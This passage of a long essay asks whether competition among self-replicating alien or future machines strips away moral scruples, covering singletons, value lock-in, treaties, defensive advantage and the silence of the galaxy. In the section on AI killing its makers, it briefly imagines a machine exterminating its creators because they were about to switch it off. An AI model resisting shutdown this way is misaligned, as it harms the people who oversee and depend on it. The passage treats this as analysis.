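It would be hard to prevent ruthless machines from arising. Error correction stops random mutations, but Bostrom notes that machines may also change in unexpected ways as they learn, upgrade themselves and exchange parts of their minds. Only a society that banned all such experiments could rule this out, and he finds that unattractive. He would rather change which machines prosper, which he thinks requires a singleton.

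Assadi gives reasons for and against expecting a world government. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animal societies, and from bands of hunters to superpowers. A new ideology could speed this up, much as Islam united the Middle East, which nobody in the year 600 would have predicted. Conquest could also speed it up. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%, and a similar burst of growth might take one of today's great powers from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the world, several countries might grow this fast at once, and today's international bodies mostly can't use force against a state that defies them.

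A singleton that spreads to other stars also has to stay unified. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require all offspring to have the same desire, and the checks would get stricter as technology improved. The singleton could put off colonising space until it knew how to do this.

The checks would have to be extremely good. If each of 100 billion colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance of being disloyal when it was founded, about 100 would be disloyal. Keeping the expected number of further rebellions below one over the next billion years would require each colony's chance of rebelling to be below one in 10¹⁸ per century.

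A few rebellions needn't destroy the singleton, though. Suppose that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If a colony rebels and the nearest loyal one is ten light years away, loyal ships can arrive 110 years after the rebellion, because the news takes ten years to reach them and the journey takes 100. Ships from a capital 10,000 light years away would arrive after 110,000 years. Each region would therefore need the power to act without orders, and the singleton would have to rely mainly on shared goals to hold the regions together. Rebels would be most dangerous while there were still empty stars, because they could multiply there faster than the loyal colonies did.

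Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life. But a short gap between singletons might make scruples only slightly less common. In 100,000 years of open competition, the share of machines with a scruple that slowed growth by 1% would fall from 50% to about 48%, and the next singleton could make up the loss with subsidies.

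A bigger danger is that the singleton itself is ruthless, since ruthlessness may have helped it win if it came to power by conquest. Assadi observes that competition can change what the competitors value before anyone stops the competition, and whoever then chooses the future will act on those changed values. Bostrom also warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

A singleton on one planet would not end competition between planets either. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Assadi leaves this aside to keep his subject manageable, but it may be the main problem for alien machines.

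### Goals that don't change

Bostrom's solution for distant colonies requires machines whose goals stay the same for an extremely long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this feasible. They think AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and that institutions built from such machines would very likely pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

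Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Machines don't have to die, and Assadi adds that people could reset a machine to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Bostrom similarly suggests that before an upload changes itself, it could make a copy and give the copy the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

Keeping goals unchanged would be easiest if a machine stored them in a separate file that learning couldn't alter. In today's neural networks, whatever serves as a goal is spread through the same connections that hold everything else, so new learning can change it. Storage also wears out. In an online discussion, Finnveden accepts that error correction won't save data on a hard drive that has lost its magnetism. If storage lasts ten years, machines that want to keep their goals for a billion years have to move them to new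 storage 100 million times. He also concedes that machines with some value systems might not consider the investment worthwhile, for example if they cared much less about the future than about the present.

*Weak point in "most important century"* belongs to a series of essays on how this century could affect the very long run. It lists lock-in among the series' weakest points and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". But it also says that societies with very advanced technology might want to lock in their values because they have more control over the world and may have less to gain from further change.

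Stable goals don't end competition. If half the machines are permanently merciful and half permanently ruthless, the ruthless half can outgrow the merciful half as long as mercy is a disadvantage, and no merciful machine will become ruthless to keep up. So stable goals protect scruples only if nearly all the competing machines start with them, or if something else limits the competition.

### Agreements among several powers

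Several independent powers might agree to keep a moral limit that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it kept it alone. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who began to manage their own waters in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Every day each fisher moved on to the next spot. No outside authority enforced these rules, but anyone who took the wrong spot would have been found by the fisher whose turn it was to use it.

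Agreements between hostile powers are harder. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that state 60% of the disputed territory, but once it had the extra land it might be strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi discusses some remedies. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it automatically. Cryptography might let them prove facts about their weapons without revealing anything else.

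But somebody could tamper with the robots or the inspection equipment. In 2015, entrants in a programming competition called the Underhanded C Contest had to write software for checking nuclear warheads before they were dismantled. The code had to look sound to experts but still let a state cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because the code of an AI like today's might be no easier to understand than a brain.

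Distance makes some kinds of cheating more serious than others. If a member 1,000 light years away secretly drops a scruple that slows its growth by 1%, the others may need 11,000 years to hear of it and send ships at a tenth of the speed of light. By then the cheater is less than 1% ahead of where it would have been. But if it spends those 11,000 years building weapons, the ships may arrive too late. Treaties about growth could therefore work even if inspectors took thousands of years to arrive, while treaties about weapons would need inspectors on the spot. Growth would also be easier to detect from far away, since a dismantled planet would be visible and a new line of code in a weapon wouldn't.

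An agreement may also fail because a civilization refuses to join. If each civilization had an independent 99% chance of joining, all would join about 90% of the time if there were ten, 37% if there were 100, and almost never if there were 1,000. The members would then have to restrain the outsiders or defend themselves against them.

Competitors would have less to disagree about if their values converged. Assadi considers several reasons why human values might converge. Rich people may have less to gain from fighting over wealth, some moral disputes may really be about facts, and careful reflection may lead people to similar conclusions, whether or not there are objective moral truths. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were aiming for flight. People might likewise reach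 an excellent future by aiming for it. This is encouraging only for those who aim at the same thing. Two alien species might reflect for a million years and still want different things, because they started with different instincts.

### When defence is cheaper than attack

If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a civilization can keep its scruples without controlling its rivals or trusting them. Assadi compares this to the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most of the good land on the major continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands, so people there could go on hunting and gathering. That protection lasted until ships improved, and a machine civilization's defensive advantage would likewise have to survive every later invention.

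Distance favours defenders, as Hanson's frontier colonists would find. But destroying a planet is much easier than conquering it. A million-tonne projectile at a tenth of the speed of light would hit with about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A civilization that collected all the light of a star like the Sun would gather that much energy in about a thousandth of a second. A living planet can't move out of the way, though its inhabitants could protect themselves by spreading out over thousands of space habitats.

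The following example uses two neighbouring machine civilizations. Each has settled a region of 1,000 stars, and in each region ten of the stars have planets with living creatures that can't defend themselves. The merciful civilization refuses to destroy any inhabited world, whether the inhabitants are animals or machines, and leaves those ten stars alone. The ruthless one dismantles the living planets and uses all its stars. Each star in use supplies one unit of resources for war, and an attacker has to spend k units to overcome one unit of defence. The ruthless civilization can then conquer the merciful one if

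1,000 > k × 990

| Cost of overcoming one unit of defence (k) | Units needed to conquer the merciful civilization | Units the ruthless civilization has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 495 | 1,000 | The ruthless civilization takes both regions |
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | The ruthless civilization wins narrowly |
| 1.1 | 1,089 | 1,000 | Both survive |
| 5 | 4,950 | 1,000 | Both survive |

When attacking takes few resources, at k = 0.5, the merciful civilization is also strong enough to conquer its neighbour. But it would have to destroy inhabited worlds to do so, so it waits, and loses everything to the first attack. A scruple that reduced its resources by only 1% led to its destruction, and none of the surviving machines has that scruple.

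When k is 5, both civilizations can last indefinitely. The ruthless one might try to outgrow its neighbour first, but if it grows 1% faster, it will be only about 1.2 times as large when the galaxy is full. The merciful machines then stay merciful and keep their ten living planets. The creatures in the ruthless region die in either case, because they have no defences and so don't benefit from an advantage in defence.

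Every row of the table would be the same if living people, rather than machines, ran the merciful civilization with the same 990 units. Their bodies would matter only if they changed the number of units or the value of k. For instance, if living people could use only a tenth as much energy as machines, they would have 99 units and would need k to be above about 10.

The example assumes that the merciful civilization's stars can help defend each other. If help always came too late, the ruthless civilization could send the resources of 100 stars against one star at a time, and k would have to be at least 100. Colonies may also fail for other reasons, and rivals could then compete for the empty stars. But only about 5% of the stars in a compact territory of a million would be on its border, so the territory's own colonies could resettle most of the empty stars before rivals reached them.

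Assadi combines his three conditions into a minimum probability of an evolutionary future, on the assumption that such a future is inevitable if none of them holds:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong advantage for defence, given neither of these)

If these probabilities were 60%, 70% and 50%, the minimum would be 21%. He gives no estimates, because his point is that only very confident beliefs would justify ignoring the possibility. To get the minimum below 1% with three equal probabilities, one would need to think that each condition had an almost 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones failed. But the formula doesn't give a minimum for the scruples claim, because an evolutionary future could still contain scruples that were useful or only a slight disadvantage.

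### Waiting until the race is over

Moral machines might not need to end the competition if they can claim their share of territory first. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman, who imagines colonists that spread as fast as possible and make people happy afterwards. Shulman estimates that the extra instructions for doing this might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion, which would put it a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far this handicap can grow, because it puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. Without that limit, even a tiny handicap could be decisive in an endless universe.

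In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues more generally that "what natural selection selects for is patience", since anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want to do with them later. A lineage that spends a tenth of its growth on present pleasures falls behind more patient ones. Selection hasn't worked like this on Earth, he says, because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and humans can't reliably pass their values on to their children. Machines might be able to do both.

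A commenter on Christiano's essay objects that machines with stable long-term goals might be less efficient than their competitors. Christiano replies that a competitor who can't reason about the future should lose in the long run unless it wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else, so his reply is weakest when attacking takes few resources.

Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that those who don't put reproduction first will become a declining fraction of the future. Even building a useful bridge can be a mistake if it slows the builders' own growth. An altruist who planned to be kind after the race was over would therefore have to behave almost exactly like a selfish competitor until then. If rivals went on replacing each other's colonies forever, that time would never come. Patience works only if something, such as strong defences, eventually makes it safe to stop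 competing.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that fanatics can be patient too. In his model, a group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average. He starts with 1% patient altruists, 0.2% fanatics and 98.8% people who care mainly about the short term, and gives them growth rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics overtake them. Crawford made up these rates and doesn't claim that fanatics will always spread faster, but he thinks they are more likely to "violate side-constraints", the moral limits on how one may pursue a goal.

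Patience protects those limits least. In another essay, Buhler (2023) argues that agents who care most about avoiding suffering are at a disadvantage, and that postponing their concern doesn't always help, because some suffering comes from the race itself, through wars or the use of suffering minds as tools. If workers that suffer are more productive, a patient machine that wants to end suffering has a reason to use them until the galaxy is full. At one doubling every 10,000 years, filling it would take about 370,000 years.

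Patience can therefore preserve a machine's moral aim while removing its scruples about how to achieve it. Suppose a machine wants as many living planets as possible to survive. It would destroy ten of them to win a territory where a rival would have destroyed 1,000. A machine with a firm rule against destroying living planets would refuse, and the rival would take the territory. Patient machines could make up for some wrongs later, such as by returning stolen metal with interest, but they couldn't bring back the creatures they had killed.

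The merciful civilization in the example has the same choice when attacking takes few resources. By striking first, it could save its own ten living planets, and the other ten if the ruthless civilization had not yet dismantled them. But it would have to destroy worlds full of machine minds, which would violate its scruple.

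## What the failure to observe alien machines shows

Self-copying machines have had plenty of time to reach us, whether or not competition between them ever ends, but nobody has found one. Brin (1983) argued in *The Great Silence* that if ships can settle the galaxy at speeds well below that of light, spacefaring species, "or their machine surrogates", should be everywhere in it.

### How quickly machines could cross the galaxy

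Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that set out at roughly the speed of Voyager 1. The probes gained speed by swinging past stars, as real spacecraft do with planets, until they reached about 1% of light speed. At each star, a probe released a copy of itself, and both flew on to unvisited stars. A single probe took about 100 million years to visit 200,000 stars, while a self-copying fleet took about a million years. Extrapolating to the whole galaxy gives roughly ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

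The simulated probes gather material for their copies from the thin gas between the stars, never make a copying error, and always know where every other probe is going, which would require messages to travel faster than light. The simulated stars are also packed about ten times as densely as those near the Sun. The estimate leaves no time for delays, because just crossing 100,000 light years at 1% of the speed of light takes ten million years. But a fleet that took 100 times as long would still finish within a tenth of the galaxy's age.

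Probes that do not copy themselves take far longer to explore the galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan describe an earlier simulation in which eight probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, flew at a tenth of the speed of light and needed almost 300 million years to explore 4% of the galaxy. At that rate, exploring the whole galaxy would take more than seven billion years. A civilization that never let its machines copy themselves could therefore easily have missed us.

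The simulated slingshot probes also never stop. At 1% of the speed of light, one would cross the region of the planets in about five weeks, and nobody would have noticed one that came through in the Middle Ages. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) points out that probes flying past stars without leaving significant evidence don't affect the Fermi question. The argument from our failure to observe alien machines therefore requires machines that stop and build something.

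*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes machines that could spread between stars. Its example is a 10-kilogram seed probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. The probe's kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. The probe doesn't have to copy itself perfectly. If settlements repair their machines, scavenge parts and each launch two or three more probes, there could be between a million and a billion settlements within a few million years. Nobody knows whether a 10-kilogram machine could start an industry, but even a 1,000-tonne machine would need less than 1% of the energy humanity uses in a year to reach that speed.

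### Absent, quiet or far away

We see no such machines, so they are absent from our part of the galaxy, quiet, or so far away that neither they nor their light has reached us. These possibilities affect the three claims differently.

| Answer | Prevalence claim | Selection claim | Scruples claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent because technological species are rare | Unaffected, because the ratio of machine to biological civilizations doesn't depend on how often civilizations arise | No evidence either way | No evidence either way |
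| Absent because machines die out early | Much weaker, because it depends on machines outlasting their makers | Weaker over long periods | Competition has too little time to work |
| Quiet | Can be true | Can be true if machines displace their makers and then stay at home | Weaker here, because a race for territory would probably be visible |
| Far away | Can be true | Can be true | Can be true |

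Explanations that depend on how machines behave have to cover nearly all machine civilizations, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. Let K be the number of civilizations that built capable machines early enough to reach us, s the chance that the machines outlive their makers, and q the chance that the surviving machines spread visibly. If the civilizations are independent, the chance that none of them has spread visibly is

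(1 − s·q)^K

If K is 1,000 and both s and q are 10%, the chance of silence is 0.004%. For silence to have an even chance, s·q has to be about 0.07%. That would be the case if, for example, machines died with their makers 97.4% of the time and stayed quiet in 97.4% of the remaining cases. Milan Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, think that a "patchwork solution" of this kind may be our best option. But if K is zero or one, we don't need to assume any special behaviour to explain the silence.

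The calculation would be wrong if a single cause determined what happened to all the civilizations. For instance, an unavoidable engineering flaw that destroyed every thinking machine within a century would explain all 1,000 cases.

### When AI kills its makers

An AI that kills its makers would explain why we see no biological aliens, but not why we see no machines. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this objection to Garrett's estimate that civilizations last 100 to 200 years. It says that limit may apply to biological civilizations, but we should be able to detect the activity of the machines that replaced them. Machines able to defeat a technological species could presumably also build spacecraft.

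One reply is that the machines are destroyed too, as they would be in the nuclear war that Garrett describes. A machine might also cause its own failure by killing the only people able to run its power stations and chip factories, but a clever one would wait until robots could do the work. This reply is therefore more plausible for automated weapons that get out of control than for a superintelligence with a plan.

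The other reply is that the machines survive but don't spread. This requires a machine aggressive enough to exterminate its makers but content to stay in its home system for a billion years afterwards. That is possible, since a machine might kill its makers only because they were about to switch it off, and then have no enemies left. But it would still have reasons to leave, because its star will eventually die, and a copy at another star would protect it against accidents. It's hard to believe that every such machine would ignore those reasons.

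### Why machines might stay quiet

Rees and Livio avoid this difficulty because their machines take over without necessarily killing anybody. In Scientific American, they ask whether machine civilizations that last for billions of years make the Fermi question much harder to answer, and reply "not really", because such machines may not want to expand. Their answer depends on their view that natural selection won't act on machines. That view would be wrong if even a few machines founded colonies that inherited their desire to expand.

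In 2026 the astrophysicist Sergei Popov offered another reason why we might see no alien machines. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, he argues that civilizations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI won't colonise the galaxy if the main motives are prestige and romance. The paper responds that there are practical motives too. A civilization might send probes to study other planets, back up its knowledge, or store the genomes of its living things where one disaster can't destroy them all. The paper expects such machines to replicate slowly and under control, because a strategic AI would treat runaway copying as a major risk.

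Even this kind of expansion would leave small machines near many stars, possibly including ours. The paper takes their absence as evidence that no old civilization within reach of us ever expanded even this much. But nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule them out. Freitas argued in 1983 that we had overestimated our ability to detect alien probes, and that we won't find any that their builders wanted to hide. No telescope on Earth could spot a 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt.

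If alien machines exist but are too quiet for us to detect, that is evidence against the view that competition between machines is fierce and universal. If machines fought over every star, the winners would be using the stars they had won. A galaxy of quiet machines would suggest that something had stopped them from competing for territory. It might be moral restraint, a ruler, a treaty or lack of interest, and we couldn't tell which from Earth.

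Garrett's model of the detection window explains the narrower puzzle of why we might hear nothing. If one machine civilization arises per century and each is detectable for only 20 years, the chance that we could detect even one in the galaxy now is about 18%. Better telescopes would help little. Even if the range of technology we can detect became a billion times wider, going from a ratio of 10⁶ to 10¹⁵, the window would be only 2.5 times as long. Garrett notes that our own radio transmissions went from a few powerful antennas to billions of weak, directional devices well within 50 years.

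Failed radio searches are weak evidence against machine civilizations, because a civilization may use radio for only a short time. But its mines, factories and probes would still be there after it had given up radio, so this doesn't explain why we haven't seen any. If one new civilization had arisen per century over the past four billion years, there would have been 40 million of them. For an even chance that none had built machines that spread visibly, the chance of any one doing so would have to be less than one in 50 million.

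### Why a civilization might refuse to build copying machines

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 by arguing that sensible civilizations wouldn't build self-replicating probes. According to Nicholson and Forgan's summary, Sagan and Newman feared that copying errors would produce probes with different goals, which would multiply like cancer cells and might destroy whatever the original probes had set out to find. A civilization that held back for this reason would be acting to protect itself rather than out of moral concern.

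Tipler had already argued in 1980 that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build safeguards against mutation at least as good as those in living cells. Nicholson and Forgan don't accept everything Tipler's side says about mutation, but they agree that the danger isn't enough to stop every civilization from building such probes. Sagan and Newman's argument also has an awkward consequence, because if one careless civilization can infect the whole galaxy, the absence of any infection means that either every civilization has been careful or there have been very few.

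In *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, Ellery (2019) traces Sagan and Tipler's disagreement over whether other civilizations exist to different starting points. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is not special, so other civilizations should exist. Tipler relied on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, which here is that we see no other civilizations because there are none.

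Alternatively, the probes may exist and be the reason for the silence. Brin's essay *Xenology* discusses "deadly probes" like the Berserkers in Saberhagen's fiction. A civilization might release such machines by accident, and they might then make life rare throughout the galaxy. If the probes are intelligent, machines would then be the most common surviving intelligence. But their ruthlessness would come from their makers' mistake, so it wouldn't support the claim that competition removes scruples.

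Our survival is evidence against deadly probes, but how strong that evidence is depends on what triggers them. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, which a distant telescope could detect, for more than two billion years. Probes that attacked every planet with life would have had time to reach us from anywhere in the galaxy. Probes that attack only radio users are much harder to rule out. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, our signals take d years to reach a probe d light years away, and the probe takes another 10·d years to arrive. After a century of broadcasting, our survival therefore rules out only probes within about nine light years, a region with around ten stars.

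Probes might also prey on other probes and so keep the galaxy empty. Nicholson and Forgan cite Keith Wiley's objection that predators would find it hard to catch explorers moving outward at top speed if they were no faster themselves. Wiley concedes that explorers that had settled in a system would be vulnerable. Predators could therefore remove machines from the older parts of a settled region, but the predators would still be there for us to notice.

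### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed version of the argument that we see no aliens because they are far away. In its model, a civilization is "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. The model also assumes that no new grabby civilization arises inside a region that another already holds.

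The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. Suppose that evolution has to pass through n hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them then grows as the available time to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars live about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future, and humans are very early. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, so a civilization that finds itself in empty space has to arise before then.

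They fit the model's three parameters to observations.

| Parameter | What they estimate it from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps, as a power n | The timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilizations arise | The assumption that humanity's date is typical of when they begin | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | The absence of visible alien regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

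The estimate of speed is the least obvious. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilization that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible to us for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Fast expanders are therefore hard to see before they arrive, because they have already reached almost all the places from which they are visible, and no new grabby civilization can start there. Hanson and colleagues calculate that speeds below about a third of the speed of light do not fit well with the fact that we see no such civilizations.

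"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. If there is one grabby civilization per million galaxies, then with the number of galaxies the paper assumes, neighbouring civilizations are roughly 800 million light years apart.

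This model of expansion doesn't specify whether grabby aliens are machines or living things, but the speeds it requires favour machines. The 100,000-tonne ship for a living crew in the earlier example would need about 2,300 years of humanity's present energy use to reach half the speed of light, while a one-tonne machine would need about eight days' worth. A civilization that had harnessed whole stars could supply enough energy for either.

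Grabby aliens do not have to be ruthless either. Hanson and colleagues argue that repeated colonisation selects for behaviour that helps colonists spread, and that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant". But they accept that grabby aliens might let other civilizations develop inside their territory. A civilization that spread at high speed and left every planet with life alone would fit the model as well as one that destroyed them.

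In the model, Rees and Livio's contemplative machines could be near us only if it is extremely rare for quiet civilizations to become grabby. If grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones and there are six hard steps, we could expect another civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if there were more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million if quiet civilizations last a million years, or about 10,000 if they are machines that last a billion years.

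All of this depends on humans being early, and we may not be. Planets of small stars might be uninhabitable because of flares, or because one side always faces the star. If advanced life requires three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 15 billion years, we are still in the first tenth of all advanced life to appear, but that is hardly early enough to need aliens as an explanation. Hanson and colleagues object that ruling out small stars assumes that advanced life can arise only in ways similar to ours. They also consider that grabby aliens might change their regions so subtly that we haven't noticed. In that case the aliens could expand more slowly, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders in the sky.

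### Where to look for machines

Even supporters of the prevalence claim disagree about where machines would be found. Shostak, in *ET machines sought by astronomer*, suggests searching near hot stars, black holes and neutron stars because machines need energy and matter. Ćirković and Bradbury expect efficiency to matter more. Because the Landauer limit falls with temperature, they predict that advanced civilizations will migrate to the cold outskirts of the galaxy.

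Far from the galaxy's centre, the temperature of a large object warmed only by starlight falls with the square root of its distance from the centre. A computer four times as far out would therefore be at half the temperature and could do twice as much computation with each joule, until it reached the 2.7 kelvin of the cosmic background radiation. Fewer stars explode there too, but the scarcity of matter limits how far out a civilization could usefully go. Ćirković and Bradbury think a compact civilization could make the trip slowly as stored information, and they compare such civilizations to city-states rather than empires. They admit that their most controversial assumption is that all advanced civilizations will try to process information as efficiently as possible.

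The disagreement is only partial, because Shostak also recommends Bok globules, dark clouds of gas and dust at about 10 kelvin. Ćirković and Bradbury also mention giant molecular clouds as possible local centres for computing, but they doubt that many civilizations would want to live there, because these clouds last only about a million years and produce stars that explode.

Whether machines would do better near a bright star or somewhere cold depends on how quickly they need to compute. A star 100,000 times as bright as the Sun could power 10,000 times as much computing per second, even if the machines around it ran ten times as hot. But it would burn out in a few million years, while a Sun-like star lasts ten billion. Competition might force machines to choose the bright star. Without rivals, they could settle somewhere cold and make their fuel last. The location of any machines we found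 would therefore be some evidence of whether they had been competing.

Ćirković and Bradbury also suggest why machines might leave us alone. An advanced civilization can't be sure that its own computer designs are the best possible, so it may want younger civilizations to develop undisturbed in case they find a better one. This would protect us even if the machines had no moral concern for us, at least until they had seen our designs.

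### What searches have found

In *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, Ćirković argues that astronomers should look for large engineering works instead of messages. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with solar collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. The collectors would absorb starlight and unavoidably give off the energy as infrared heat, which the builders might not bother to hide. Rees and Livio recommend the same search. It suits the quiet machines they describe, because a civilization that never travelled to other stars could still surround its own.

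A 2015 study of about 100,000 galaxies, using data from NASA's WISE satellite, found none in which more than 85% of the starlight came out as waste heat. This rules out a civilization surrounding nearly every star in any of those galaxies. The study would not have detected a civilization that had surrounded one star in every hundred.

Searches of individual stars have produced candidates but no confirmed Dyson spheres. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched about five million stars and picked out seven candidates with extra infrared light. Radio images published in 2025 showed that a source close to one of them in the sky is a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Warm dust in that galaxy could produce the extra infrared light, so this candidate is probably the result of a chance alignment. This doesn't explain the other six, but it makes it more likely that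 they are chance alignments too.

In 2025 astronomers also examined 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system, at close range. It behaved like a comet. That December the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Green Bank Telescope at it and found no artificial radio signal, although the telescope could have detected a transmitter of about a tenth of a watt, weaker than a mobile phone. This rules out a probe that was transmitting towards us at the time on the frequencies searched, but not a silent one.

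### Telling machines from living beings

A confirmed signal wouldn't show what had sent it. Tolley points out that SETI looks for technology, and its methods can't distinguish a machine civilization from a biological one. A radio beacon or a solar collector could belong to either.

In his view, the most convincing sign of a machine civilization would be technology in a system with no trace of life. Even this would be ambiguous. The builders might have died out with all other life on their planet and left a beacon running. Or the machines might be mining a lifeless system for living owners at another star, just as people might one day put a transmitter on the far side of the Moon.

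A living planet would be even harder to interpret. Regular patches of single crops would suggest that biological beings were eating them, but farmers might move their crops indoors, leaving only cities visible. Machines might also have kept their makers alive in small farming communities after taking power, so the fields would mislead observers about who was in charge.

Tolley thinks that settling such cases would often require a probe close enough to watch who operates the machinery. Intercepted video could help if it showed a dominant species eating and mating, although he warns that a sample containing only nature programmes could mislead. On Earth today, a probe would see people driving most vehicles but nobody driving a growing number of others, and it would have to work out who had set their destinations.
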